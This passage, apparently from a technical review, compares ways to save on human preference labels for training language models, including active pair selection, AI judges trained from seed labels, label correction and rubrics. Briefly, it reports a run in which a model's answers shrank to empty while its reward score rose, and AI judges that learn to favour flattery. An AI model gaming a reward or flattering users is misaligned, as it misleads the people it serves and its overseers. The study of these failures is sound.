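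BAL-PM adds a bonus for prompts that are unlike those already in the training set. In its developers' tests, it needed about 33% fewer labels than random choice on Reddit summaries. When they tested the same reward models on news summaries, the saving was about 68%. The Reddit figure hardly changed when they replaced the underlying 7-billion-parameter language model with models of 70 and 140 billion parameters. They did not train a language model against the reward model.

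Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, reported a much bigger saving. For each prompt they drew 100 answers from Gemini Nano, a small Google model, and chose two for labelling. The labels came from a simulator, a larger reward model that Google had trained on human choices. The simulator scored both answers, used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the scores into each answer's probability of winning, and drew the winner at random with those probabilities. Gemini Nano itself stayed fixed. To test a reward model trained on these labels, they used it to pick the best of 100 answers to each new prompt, and measured how often the simulator chose that answer over an ordinary Gemini Nano answer.

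The best selection rule was double Thompson sampling. It draws one member of a ten-model ensemble at random and takes the answer that this member scores highest, then draws again until it has two different answers. It needed only about a tenth as many labels to match what random pairs achieved with 30,000. Another rule, infomax, picks the pair whose predicted preference varies most across the ensemble. It did very well early on but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suspect that infomax uses up labels on answers that earlier labels had shown to be poor, and knowing exactly how poor those answers are doesn't help to find the best one.

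### Google DeepMind's tenfold saving

Members of the same group then trained the language model as well. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, started from a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model and 200,000 prompts, with one comparison per prompt. Their simulator was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, with real human choices as its training data. They compared four algorithms:

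- In offline training, the starting model writes all the answers. The developer fits a reward model to the labels and then trains the language model against it.
- Periodic training works the same way, except that after every 25,600 labels the latest language model takes over writing the answers, and the developer retrains both models from their starting points on all the labels so far.
- In online training, both models change slightly after every 64 labels. The current language model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and a random two go to the labeller.
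- Information-directed exploration is online training in which an ensemble determines which two of the 16 answers go to the labeller.

The ensemble consists of 100 small networks on top of the reward model, which add less than 5% to its size. For each of the 120 possible pairs of the sixteen answers, every network predicts the probability that the labeller will prefer the first answer. The labeller then labels the pair with the largest variance across the 100 predictions. One prompt in the paper asks whether a remark about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and choosing between them would be almost meaningless. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral."

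With fewer than 20,000 labels, information-directed exploration matched offline training with 200,000. At $5 a label, that would be $100,000 instead of $1 million.

However, this comparison combines the gain from continual on-policy updating with the gain from targeting. The first gain is the difference between offline and online training. The second is the difference between online training and information-directed exploration, since both methods draw 16 answers and update after every 64 labels. Asghari and colleagues plot a curve for each algorithm and call both gains enormous, but they give a number only for the two combined. The tenfold figure therefore includes more than the saving from targeting, and it would probably be smaller for a developer who already collects labels on-policy.

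In earlier online methods, performance rose for a while and then collapsed. Each update raises or lowers an answer's probability in proportion to its predicted chance of winning, minus one half. Asghari and colleagues prevented this collapse by adding a small positive constant to that signal. They also tried updating the language model directly from the labels, without a reward model, and got much weaker results. A developer who copied only the rule for choosing pairs might see far less than a tenfold saving.

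The paper also projects a 1,000-fold saving, with a million labels doing the work of a billion. This comes from extending a fitted curve,

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where w(n) is the win rate against the starting model after n labels, and each algorithm has its own a and b. The win rate is 50% when n equals a, and b controls how fast the remaining losses shrink. Setting the two algorithms' win rates equal gives the number of offline labels, m, that match n labels under exploration:

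$$m = a_{\text{off}}\left(\frac{n}{a_{\text{exp}}}\right)^{b_{\text{exp}}/b_{\text{off}}}$$

If the ratio of the two b's is above 1, the advantage keeps growing as labels accumulate. The two reported savings, a measured tenfold at 20,000 labels and a conjectured 1,000-fold at a million, imply a ratio of about 2.2. With a ratio of 1.8, the projected saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold. A 1,000-fold saving at a million labels means matching the result of a billion offline labels, which is 5,000 times more than the 200,000 at which the offline experiments stopped. The formula also assumes that both win rates climb towards 100%, whereas the curves in Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiment appeared to level off.

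This result comes from a simulator, though. One scoring function produced all the labels, with random noise that followed the Bradley-Terry formula, exactly as the reward model assumes. Real labellers differ in taste and get tired, and their noise may not follow that formula. The same simulator also scored the finished models, so a model that had learned the simulator's quirks would score higher for it.

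Training would also have to wait for human labellers. With an update every 64 labels, it would wait more than 300 times to reach 20,000 labels. The weekly deliveries that Lambert describes would allow about six updates per contract. Periodic training suits that schedule better, but in this experiment its first update came at 25,600 labels, too late to help by 20,000.

### An experiment where random choice did as well

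In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared random and targeted choice of which pairs to label, keeping everything else the same. They trained four open models of up to seven billion parameters with online DPO, drawing both kinds of pairs from the current model. Three reward models and three sizes of GPT-5 supplied the labels. Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 of 27 combinations of labeller, model and task, although many of the differences were within the noise. When GPT-5 labelled pairs for the seven-billion-parameter model, training on random pairs led to a 54.7% win rate over the starting model, while training on targeted pairs led to 49.0%, slightly worse than no training.

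Targeting was also about 20 times slower. One cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds, compared with nine for random choice. Oh and colleagues think this makes targeting hard to recommend. That is fair when an AI judge labels for a few cents, but the argument is much weaker for human labels. Even if a whole cycle yielded only one $5 label and computing time cost $10 an hour, the extra three minutes would add 48 cents.

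Targeting did seem to protect one weak model from collapse. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness with labels from either of two reward models, its accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by an average of 10 or 12 percentage points under random choice but barely changed under targeting. These averages come from three runs each, and a few disastrous runs dominate them. In one Gemma-2B run, the answers got shorter until they were all empty, while the win rate according to the reward model kept rising. But targeting didn't always help. On general instructions, a three-billion-parameter Llama model lost nine points on average under targeting and gained one under random choice.

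The selection rule may explain the poor result. It first keeps the prompts on which the language model's answers are least predictable, then takes the pairs of answers with the largest predicted gap in reward. Neither step measures how uncertain the model is about people's preferences. Answers to a request for a poem are unpredictable even if the reward estimates for all of them are accurate, and a large predicted gap means the model is already confident about which answer people prefer. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one rule, so their result is better evidence against that rule than against targeting in general.

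### Near-ties or clear gaps?

The rule came from Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, who wanted large gaps because they hoped to find the model's confident mistakes. DPO gives each labelled pair a weight of 1/(1 + e^g), where g is the predicted gap in favour of the answer the labeller chose. If the model predicts a gap of 3 between two answers, the pair gets a weight of 0.05 when the labeller agrees and 0.95 when the labeller disagrees. A confident mistake therefore changes the model about 20 times as much as a confident success. With GPT-4 as the labeller and models of about one billion parameters, Muldrew and colleagues improved win rates by 1% to 6% on average.

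A near-tie has a weight of 0.5 whichever answer the labeller picks. A pair with a predicted gap of 3 has a higher average weight only if the model is wrong about it more than half the time. The argument therefore works only for a model that is often confidently wrong, though this calculation ignores how much the two answers differ, which also affects the size of the update.

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, found a model that was confidently wrong less often than that. They sampled eight answers per prompt from an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had already had one round of preference training, and labelled pairs of answers with an existing reward model, PairRM. On the pairs with the largest predicted gap, the model's prediction was right 63% of the time. At a gap of 3, that accuracy would give an average weight of 0.38, below the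 0.5 of a near-tie.

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, labelling the pair with the smallest gap worked better than choosing a pair at random, and labelling the pair with the largest gap worked worse than random. Over three rounds, the smallest-gap rule kept improving the model, while random choice improved it moderately at first and then made it worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that Muldrew and colleagues got the opposite result because they started from a base model with very few labels, so confident mistakes were common.

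Results from Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, fit that explanation. On Llama-2-7B, the large-gap rule did well in the first round but later did worse than random choice, presumably because most of the confident predictions were correct by then and labelling them taught the model little.

If the best rule changes during training, the timing of labelling might matter too. Yang and colleagues tested different ways of splitting a fixed number of prompts across three rounds. With GPT-4 as the judge, the final model won 13.5% of comparisons against GPT-4's answers when most prompts were in the first round, 13.1% with an even split, and 12.1% when most were in the last round. The even split did slightly better in PairRM's own judgements, so the evidence for using most prompts early is weak, but using most of them late did worst under both judges.

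Lin and colleagues' own method is a form of optimal design that uses the whole network in place of fixed features. For each pair, they compute the gradient, the direction in which training on that pair would push the model's weights, and compress it to 8,192 numbers. They then select pairs whose directions earlier labels have not covered, rather than looking for near-ties or clear gaps. In each round, they labelled 50 of 3,000 pairs, using reward models in place of people. The method did best overall on two datasets and three models of two to seven billion parameters. But they note that the choice of selection rule matters less for larger models and very noisy data, and a developer of a leading chatbot has to deal with both.

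They also found that which data are most useful depends on the model. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two datasets to make two models, then trained each on the same three sets of preferences. One set was the best for one model and produced the lowest win rate for the other. Human labels chosen for the current model may therefore be poor value for its successor.

### What clear gaps teach

The strongest evidence for clear gaps between selection rules comes from *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026). They collected answers from 30 open models, ranging from very small to large, and used an ensemble to predict each answer's score and how uncertain that score was. Each selection rule picked one pair of answers per prompt for a prompted judge to label. They then trained the same eight-billion-parameter model on each rule's pairs, once with DPO and once as a reward model.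 The table shows the improvements over the model before this training, on scales from 0 to 1. They treat differences below 0.008 in the middle column and 0.02 in the last as noise.

| Pair chosen for each prompt | Gain with DPO, average of four benchmarks | Gain as a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain preference (infomax) | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two answers that may be the best (double Thompson sampling) | 0.023 | 0.224 |
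| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| One probably good answer, one probably bad (DRTS) | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| A large Qwen model's answer and a tiny one's, with no labelling | 0.137 | 0.100 |

DPO worked better with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by either of the two large-gap rules than with 60,000 random pairs. Reward models gained less, needing about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full dataset, a saving of about a third. Double Thompson sampling, which did best in Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiment, did worse than random selection on both measures. It often paired two strong answers, and Melikidze and colleagues argue that DPO learns more from a strong answer paired with a weak one.

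The bottom row is a reason for caution about taking these results as advice on using human labels. The method there uses no labels and assumes that the answer from a Qwen model of 32 billion parameters is better than the answer from one of 0.6 billion, yet it produced the best DPO model of the six. The pairs must have been useful because their answers showed the model what to imitate and what to avoid, while the verdict on which was better added little. An AI judge could label such a predictable pair for 5 cents, leaving the $5 that a human label costs for a less obvious pair. However, the method made a much worse reward model than random choice did, and its lead disappeared under two alternatives to DPO.

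Yang and colleagues, who favour near-ties, drew all their answers from the model they were training. The true gaps between such answers are probably small, so a large predicted gap is often a mistake. Melikidze and colleagues drew their answers from models of very different quality, and many of the large gaps between those answers are real. The two findings are compatible if clear gaps help when they are real and the model has not yet learned from them.

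Information-directed exploration uses both kinds of pair. The labeller sees the most uncertain pair, and these seed labels train the reward model, which serves as the AI judge. The language model then learns mostly from pairs with a clear gap, made of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers among the 16, which the reward model judges. DPO cannot separate these two roles, because each direct label has to provide both new information about preferences and a good training example. That may be why infomax did worse than random choice with DPO, while a very similar rule did so well at Google DeepMind. The evidence for this explanation is thin, because neither study tested it and infomax's small lead over random choice for reward models is within the noise.

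Near-ties would also cost more if people labelled them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they counted every label as equally expensive, although some pairs are harder to judge. Their experiment treated PairRM's verdicts as the truth, and PairRM takes no longer to judge a near-tie than any other pair. If near-ties take people twice as long, $10,000 pays for 1,000 of them instead of 2,000 ordinary pairs, and many of the verdicts will be close to random.

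### How the savings compare with theory

Asghari and colleagues put the savings in earlier work at two- to fivefold. The theory of noisy labels allows a saving of order 1/η, where η is the error rate of the best possible rule. Melo and colleagues cite 60% to 75% agreement between labellers on preference data. If every labeller disagrees with the majority equally often on every pair, that range corresponds to error rates of about 28% to 15% and savings of about 3.6- to 6.8-fold.

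The measured savings are mostly within this range or below it. BAL-PM cut the number of labels needed by factors of 1.5 and 3.1, and Melikidze and colleagues' reward models cut it by a factor of about 1.5. Low savings are unsurprising, because the formula leaves out constants and because any real reward model makes errors beyond those caused by disagreement among people, which lowers the possible saving. The match is too loose to confirm the theory, but it suggests that a developer who expects a tenfold saving from targeting alone is being optimistic.

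Dwaracherla and colleagues nevertheless found a tenfold saving with noisy labels and no on-policy updating. Their simulator gave the same verdict twice on a pair only about 62% of the time, which implies an error rate of at least 25%, and the theory predicts a saving of about fourfold at that rate. But the theory compares methods by their average error over a whole pool of pairs, whereas this experiment tested whether the reward model could find the best of 100 answers. Only the ranking near the top matters for that, and double Thompson sampling concentrated on the answers that might be best. Random labelling used most of its labels on comparisons that hardly affected the test, because a random pair has less than a 1% chance of containing two of the ten best answers.

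The other large savings also come from comparisons that the theory doesn't cover. At Google DeepMind, offline training used labels on a different pool of answers, those written by the starting model. Melikidze and colleagues' six- to twelvefold saving with DPO came largely from giving the model better examples, as the success of the unlabelled Qwen pairs shows. Oh and colleagues found no saving, but their rule selects confident predictions, and no theorem guarantees a saving for such a rule.

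### How many of these labels came from people

None of these eight studies from 2024 to 2026 collected new human labels. Google's two studies and Lin and colleagues' used reward models trained on human choices. Yang and colleagues used PairRM. Muldrew and colleagues used prompted judges, as did Melikidze and colleagues, and Oh and colleagues used both reward models and prompted judges. Only Melo and colleagues used stored human verdicts, so theirs is the only experiment in which the labels each rule selected contained real human disagreement. It could not test on-policy labelling, because nobody had judged the answers a newly trained model would write.

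With the saving Melo and colleagues reported on the Reddit summaries, the running case's 2,000 human labels would be as useful as about 3,000 labels on randomly chosen pairs, which is equivalent to $5,000 of extra labelling. With a tenfold saving, they would be as useful as 20,000, but the developer would have to update both models about 30 times and wait for people to label 64 new pairs before each update.

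## Can a few human labels train a judge that labels the rest?

A developer who uses human labels as seed labels to train an AI judge pays for them once, and the judge can then label any number of items. In the running case, $2,500 buys 500 seed labels. If the judge can learn enough from those, the other $7,500 buys 150,000 AI labels, at under 7 cents each with the seed labels included. The same $10,000 would buy only 2,000 direct labels.

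The more pairs a judge labels, the more mistakes it makes. Suppose a judge labels 150,000 pairs, and in 10% of them one answer flatters the user while the other gives a correction the user needs. People choose the correction. If the judge always picks the flattery but gets every other pair right, it produces 15,000 wrong labels, all of which train the model to flatter. A judge that instead makes mistakes on a random 10% of pairs also produces 15,000 wrong labels, but it labels 13,500 of the 15,000 flattery pairs correctly, so the model still learns that people want the correction. Both judges agree with people on 90% of pairs. Buying more AI labels reduces the effect of the random mistakes but not the bias toward flattery.

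A random sample of 500 seed labels would include about 50 flattery pairs, probably enough to expose the problem. If flattery appeared in only one pair in 500, the sample would have a 37% chance of including none, while 300 wrong labels went into the training data.

The 150,000 AI labels can't contain more information about people's preferences than the seed labels and the judge's earlier training provide. They can still work better than direct labels, probably because grading an answer takes less learning than writing one. A pretrained language model already represents much of what makes an answer good, so a few hundred examples may be enough to train a judge to use it, while changing how a model writes takes many more.

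### The same 500 labels, used both ways

In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) compared two ways to use 500 human labels from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human choices between chatbot answers. They trained one copy of each language model directly on the 500 labelled pairs with DPO. They also used the 500 labels to fit a judge, then trained another copy with DPO on up to 50,000 pairs that the judge had labelled. The judge was a linear probe, a weighted sum of a language model's internal activations at the end of an answer, and took under a minute to fit.

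An AI judge then compared the two copies' answers. For a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the copy with the probe's labels won 47% of comparisons and lost 29%. That copy also won more often than it lost for three of four smaller models, though in one case by only 0.4 percentage points. In a small check, verdicts from four human annotators favored the same side as the AI judge's did in the wider set of experiments.

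Galatolo and Beloucif then gave the direct-label copies more human labels while keeping the probe at 500. The probe's copy was ahead for four of the five models when the direct-label copies had 1,000 labels, but behind for all five when they had 2,500. In most cases, then, 500 seed labels were as useful as somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 direct labels. At $5 a label, $2,500 spent on seed labels was as effective as $5,000 to $12,500 spent on direct labels. The probe improved little with more than 500 seed labels, so it suits very small budgets best. A developer who can afford 2,000 direct labels is already near the point where the advantage disappears.

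The probe agreed with the human labels on 57% to 62% of HH-RLHF pairs, close to the 63% agreement between human labellers. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, prompted to judge the same data without seed labels, did no better than chance. On UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 scored, the same prompted model was right 71% of the time, while a probe on a much smaller model was right 62% of the time with 500 seed labels. Seed labels seem to help most when people's choices follow a standard that the judge hasn't already learned.

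### From gold labels to 26 million pairs

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used human labels to guide much stronger AI labellers. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, whose existing labels varied in quality. For the pairs in the first stage, language models described the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a good answer needed, and how to decide between the two answers.

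A team of fewer than 20 annotators then checked some of the pairs under a strict protocol. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code, but the final verdict was theirs. Liu, Zeng and colleagues call these human labels gold and the AI labels silver. They repeated the following steps eight times:

1. Train a reward model on the silver labels, and keep the version that best predicts the gold labels.
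2. Find gold pairs on which this model is wrong or unsure, and fetch similar pairs from the unchecked pool. A wrong prediction brings in up to eight. A correct prediction made with 60% confidence brings in up to four, and one made with 90% confidence brings in one.
3. For each new pair, look up similar gold pairs and put up to eight of them in the AI labellers' prompt, along with people's verdicts. Several language models each answer repeatedly, and their combined vote becomes the silver label.
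4. Add the new human labels to the gold set and the new AI labels to the silver set.

This produced about a million pairs. The second stage covered the remaining millions without any more human work. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained a separate reward model on the gold labels alone. They kept a pair if its existing label agreed with this model and with either the main reward model or the AI labellers. They ended up with 26 million pairs.

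The gold labels therefore had four uses: picking the best version of the reward model, showing where to look for more data, serving as examples for the AI labellers and training the filter. The silver labels and the surviving public labels made up nearly all of the training data. When people checked a sample of the filter's decisions, they agreed with 86% of its decisions to keep a label and 92% of its decisions to reverse one. With only the main reward model as a filter, those figures were 78% and 79%.

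The resulting reward model has eight billion parameters and averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8.

This project used far more than a few human labels. Its annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. That was affordable at the project's own estimate of 10 to 70 cents per label, but at $5 each the labels would cost $400,000 to $600,000.

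Liu, Zeng and colleagues also suggest how to divide a $50,000 budget. They would buy 50,000 gold labels at 50 cents each and 500,000 silver labels at 5 cents each, then filter several million more pairs at 1 cent each. The gold and silver labels alone use up the $50,000, so filtering three million pairs would cost another $30,000. In the running case, half the budget would buy 1,000 gold labels. The published result used about a hundred times as many, so it is weak evidence of how well 1,000 would work.

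### What the human labels added

Liu, Zeng and colleagues measured the effect of human labels by repeating parts of the process without them. In the first round, letting AI labellers filter the new data without any human examples raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Having people filter it raised the score by 2.3 points. Showing the AI labellers similar gold pairs raised the score by 0.9 points more than unguided AI labelling did, so the examples provided some of the benefit of human labels but not all of it.

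The difference grew over the eight rounds. The score rose from 71.0 to 74.2 without human labels and reached 79.0 with them. When the researchers also reversed the labels that looked wrong and trained on those pairs, the scores were 74.5 without human labels and 83.0 with them. The version with human labels also trained on the gold pairs, so part of its lead may come from using them as direct labels.

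Human labels were worth their cost only when annotators had help. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. Those who also had the AI-written descriptions raised it to 72.1, and those who followed the full protocol, which included search engines and language models, raised it to 74.2. Quick, unaided human labels were hardly better than unguided AI labels, which matters when choosing between many cheap labels and a few careful ones.

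The researchers also compared different labellers with the gold labels. Unguided AI labellers agreed with 75% of the labels on objective questions and 63% on subjective ones. With human guidance and retrieved examples, they agreed with 93% and 84%, compared with 81% and 76% for people working without AI tools. But this comparison favours the AI labellers, because the people who produced the gold labels followed guidelines drafted by language models and could consult such models as they worked. Part of the agreement therefore reflects the models' influence on the gold labels.

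Much of the finished reward model's ability was already present in its AI labellers. When the researchers pooled all the labellers' verdicts, the panel averaged 86.0 on the seven benchmarks, slightly above the reward model's 85.8. (A version of the reward model that also learned from about 14 million discarded pairs with their labels reversed reached 88.6.) The panel was better on tests of correctness, such as maths and code, while the reward model was better on most tests of general preference. This suggests that human guidance helped most on questions of taste, and that much of the achievement was training a single model to reproduce the panel's judgment when it costs much less to run.

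### Sending people to the judge's likely mistakes

Human labels can also correct an AI judge's labels one at a time. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, first had GPT-4o label every pair. To find its mistakes, they fitted a reward model to those labels and used it to score the answers in the same pairs. If GPT-4o chose answer A, and the reward model scores A at 3 and B at 1, the two agree by a margin of 2. If the reward model scores A at 0.5 and B at 1.5, they conflict. A reward model can conflict with the labels it was trained on because it learns patterns that hold across most of them, and an isolated mistake goes against those patterns.

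People label some of the pairs with small or negative margins. The method automatically reverses the labels with the most negative margins, assuming they are wrong. The next reward model is trained on the human labels, each counted four times, and the AI labels with the largest margins. Many pairs in between stay out of training until later rounds. Each round uses human labels on 1% of the full dataset, and the last reward model relabels all of it.

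On HH-RLHF, this raised accuracy on held-out pairs from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%, with human labels on 6% of the pairs. On the Reddit summaries that Melo and colleagues also used, it raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%, with human labels on 7%. Relabelling the whole dataset and training once more raised accuracy to 91.8% on HH-RLHF and 89.6% on the Reddit summaries.

Language models trained on the relabelled data did slightly better than those trained on human labels for every pair. They beat their starting model in 58.1% of comparisons on HH-RLHF, against 55.7% with full human labelling, and in 62.3% on the summaries, against 60.2%. HH-RLHF has 161,000 training pairs, so at $5 a label the cost of human labelling would fall from about $805,000 to $48,000.

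Xu and colleagues compared this with giving people the same number of randomly chosen pairs and leaving GPT-4o's labels on the rest. Accuracy rose 15.9 times as much per human label with their method on HH-RLHF, and 5.3 times as much on the summaries. That sounds like a triumph for targeting, but the random labels did not get the fourfold weight, and nobody removed doubtful AI labels from around them. A further experiment, which started from the weaker GPT-4o mini, shows how much those two steps matter:

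| Method | Accuracy on HH-RLHF after five rounds | Accuracy on Reddit summaries after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point, AI labels only | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Targeted human labels, without extra weight or removal of doubtful AI labels | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Targeted human labels alone barely helped, presumably because a few thousand corrections were too few to offset the many AI labels that were still wrong. Extra weight and cleaning without human labels didn't help either. The experiments don't include random human labels with the same weight and cleaning, so they can't isolate the value of targeting.

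A more serious problem is that no people labelled anything for this study. The human labels came from existing datasets. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all of these labels and reversed the ones that didn't match its predictions, which were 25% of the labels on HH-RLHF and 20% on the summaries. They then treated the resulting labels as the truth in every experiment.

They say they altered the labels because the originals contain many mistakes, which would end up among the hard pairs the method sends to people. They also found that models trained on the altered labels performed better. But altering the labels also removes much of the human disagreement, leaving a target that a reward model can learn. That is how accuracy can reach 91.8% on a dataset whose labellers agree with each other only about 63% of the time. In active learning theory, targeted labelling also saves the most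 when the labels are consistent and the model can learn the target. Real people would give inconsistent answers on the hardest pairs, so labelling 6% or 7% of the pairs would probably not be enough. Making the altered labels also took a human label on every pair.

The search for conflicts can also miss mistakes that GPT-4o makes consistently. If GPT-4o made the flattery mistake consistently, the reward model would learn it and agree with GPT-4o by a wide margin, so those pairs would be among the most trusted in training. People do check a sample of high-margin pairs, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data, and they check only for a broad mismatch between GPT-4o and the user.

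Using a second AI system to look for errors may help. In *ACT as Human*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label images and short texts, then asked a critic model to estimate the chance that each label was wrong. People checked the labels the critic rated most likely to be wrong. The best critic was usually a model other than GPT-4o, which fits the idea that a model tends to miss its own mistakes. However, GPT-4o was nearly as good at criticising its own labels on most tasks.

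In the main training experiments, GPT-4o did both jobs, and existing dataset labels again stood in for human labels. Models trained on the corrected labels came within two percentage points of models trained on full human labels on five of six tasks, while AI labels alone left gaps of about three to ten points. The simulated human checks covered 10% to 34% of the items, a share that Lin, Shi and colleagues set equal to GPT-4o's actual error rate. A developer would need to label a sample first to know that rate.

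They also tested a form of the 1/p weighting that Beygelzimer and colleagues use to keep targeted samples representative. This weighting is correct on average but can be very unstable. On a task of identifying car models, it cut accuracy to 11.5%, compared with 87.9% with full human labelling, because items with a tiny chance of being checked received enormous weights when they were checked. Checking the items above a suspicion threshold gave 86.0%.

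### Writing criteria instead of labels

People can also write a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good answer, and prompt an AI judge to apply it. A rubric can state a requirement that would take many labels to demonstrate, such as that a legal answer must name the jurisdiction.

AI systems can also extract rubrics from labels. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, gave a language model one labelled pair at a time and asked it to write criteria that explained the choice. A judge then tried to pick the right answer using only those criteria, and the language model revised them until the judge succeeded or the attempts ran out. The researchers then selected criteria that differed from each other as much as possible, using a determinant much like the one in D-optimal design. After 70 pairs, new criteria mostly repeated old ones, so the researchers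 stopped with about 60 criteria.

With this rubric, a Qwen judge with eight billion parameters averaged 84.6% on four benchmarks, compared with 82.0% for a Skywork-Reward-V2 model of the same size and family trained on 26 million pairs. Xie and colleagues describe this as a 370,000-fold reduction in data.

However, the same Qwen judge averaged 81.8% with no rubric, already level with the trained reward model. Learning a rubric from the 70 human-labelled pairs added 2.8 points. Learning it from AI-labelled pairs instead added almost as much, bringing the average to 84.4%, so little of the gain came from human judgment. On these benchmarks, the rubric seems mainly to have organised knowledge already in the model. The gain was larger on the harder RewardBench 2, from 74.4% to 80.9%, but AI-labelled pairs produced nearly all of that as well.

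Putting five labelled pairs in the prompt lowered the Qwen judge's average to 79.3%. The gold examples in the Skywork project did help its AI labellers, perhaps because each prompt contained examples similar to the pair being labelled.

Expert-written rubrics are more useful where models lack the experts' knowledge. *PRBench* (2025) tested whether AI judges could apply expert-written criteria to answers on 101 professional tasks. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Two of the three AI judges had a kappa of about 0.60 with the experts, compared with 0.59 between experts. So once experts have written the criteria, a good AI judge may be able to check answers in their place.

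Judging whole answers is harder. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared AI judges with panels of three experts on 100 samples. Claude Sonnet 4 alone matched the experts' majority 50% of the time, no better than chance. A majority vote of three AI judges matched it 69% of the time, plus or minus about nine points. On individual criteria, the judges were stricter than the experts. They agreed with 89% to 98% of the failures that experts found, but also failed answers that the experts thought were good enough.

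Whether rubrics are a good use of expert time depends on how many items each one covers. At the $90 an hour that AITraining.jobs reported for specialist work, ten hours spent on a rubric cost as much as 180 labels at $5. If the rubric applies to 100,000 answers, it costs less than a cent per answer. If each prompt needs its own criteria, which take half an hour to write, $10,000 pays for only about 220 prompts. A rubric may also need updating, since *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) reports gains of up to eight percentage points from adding criteria during training, compared with using a fixed human-written list.

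The judge can also write its own rubric. In the standard version that *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) uses as a baseline, a model reads only the prompt, writes four to seven yes-or-no questions about the answer, and then grades both answers against them. This takes no human time, but a model that overlooks a quality when grading will probably leave it out of the rubric too.

Good criteria can't make up for a weak judge. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), weak judges could not tell expert human writing from a model's even with a rubric, while stronger judges could.

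### Mistakes that judges have in common

A vote among several AI judges removes only the mistakes they don't share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested judges from several developers on qualities of writing such as cohesion and grammar. On cohesion, the judges gave exactly the right score 36% to 45% of the time, close to the 45% for human raters. On grammar, human raters were exactly right 50% of the time, the best AI judge 19%, and the worst less than 1%. The judges tended to fall short on the same criteria, so averaging their scores would not have closed the gap. Some of the shortfall may come from judges that mark consistently too high or too low, which a small human sample could correct.

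Shared mistakes are most dangerous when the policy makes them too. If the policy recommends an outdated drug dose and the judge learned the same dose from similar training data, the judge will approve the answer, and so will a reward model fitted to the judge's verdicts. Because the two agree, no person will be asked to review the pair. The retrieval step in the Skywork project would also miss the mistake unless the gold pairs already included a similar one, because the search starts from errors that people have exposed.

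*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) replaced 155,577 human choices from a public chatbot comparison site with an AI judge's verdicts, and 68% of the verdicts matched the human choices. At that rate, about 48,000 of 150,000 AI labels would differ from what a person chose, many of them in cases where people themselves disagree. The agreement rate doesn't show how many of the remaining differences follow a pattern that a model would learn.

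Seed labels from one group of people may also be a poor guide to another group's preferences. Galatolo and Beloucif studied how a small Llama model internally represents answers from PRISM, a dataset of preferences from many countries. Chosen and rejected answers had clearly different average representations before the model's chat training, but the difference was much smaller or gone afterwards. They conclude that models trained on mainstream preferences make poor judges for other groups. That is plausible, but a difference between averages is indirect evidence, and measuring how often such judges pick the wrong answer would be more convincing.

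The evidence on unfamiliar tasks is more encouraging. Xie and colleagues learned their rubrics from general conversations, yet the rubrics raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points on maths, 2.1 on code and 2.0 in one of two safety categories. Accuracy in the other safety category hardly changed. They expect specialised fields to need their own seed pairs.

A judge that scores well on human preferences can still be a poor source of training labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that language models improved more when trained against Skywork-Reward-V2 than against earlier reward models. The same eight-billion-parameter reward model beat the prompted judge of Melikidze and colleagues on RewardBench 2. But when they used its scores to label pairs, their fine-tuned models got significantly worse. They went back to the prompted judge and give no explanation for the result.

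## Is it better to buy many cheap labels or a few careful ones?

So far every human label has cost $5, but a developer can choose how much care to pay for. With $10,000, they could buy 200 verdicts at $50 each from people who have time to check the facts or run the code, or 20,000 snap verdicts at 50 cents each. AI labels cost even less than the snap verdicts.

*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) appears to be the first paper to measure this trade-off systematically for pretrained language models. Mallen and Belrose used yes-or-no versions of standard language tests, such as whether a sentence sensibly continues a passage. The careful labels were the tests' own answers, at an invented price of $1 each. The weak labels cost 10 cents each and came from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, fine-tuned on the same task. Mallen and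 Belrose trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on weak labels until it stopped improving, then on careful labels for other questions.

The table shows the best mix found at each budget, averaged over three tests of common sense on which guessing would score 50%. The shares are for the basic method, and the share of money assumes the whole budget was spent.

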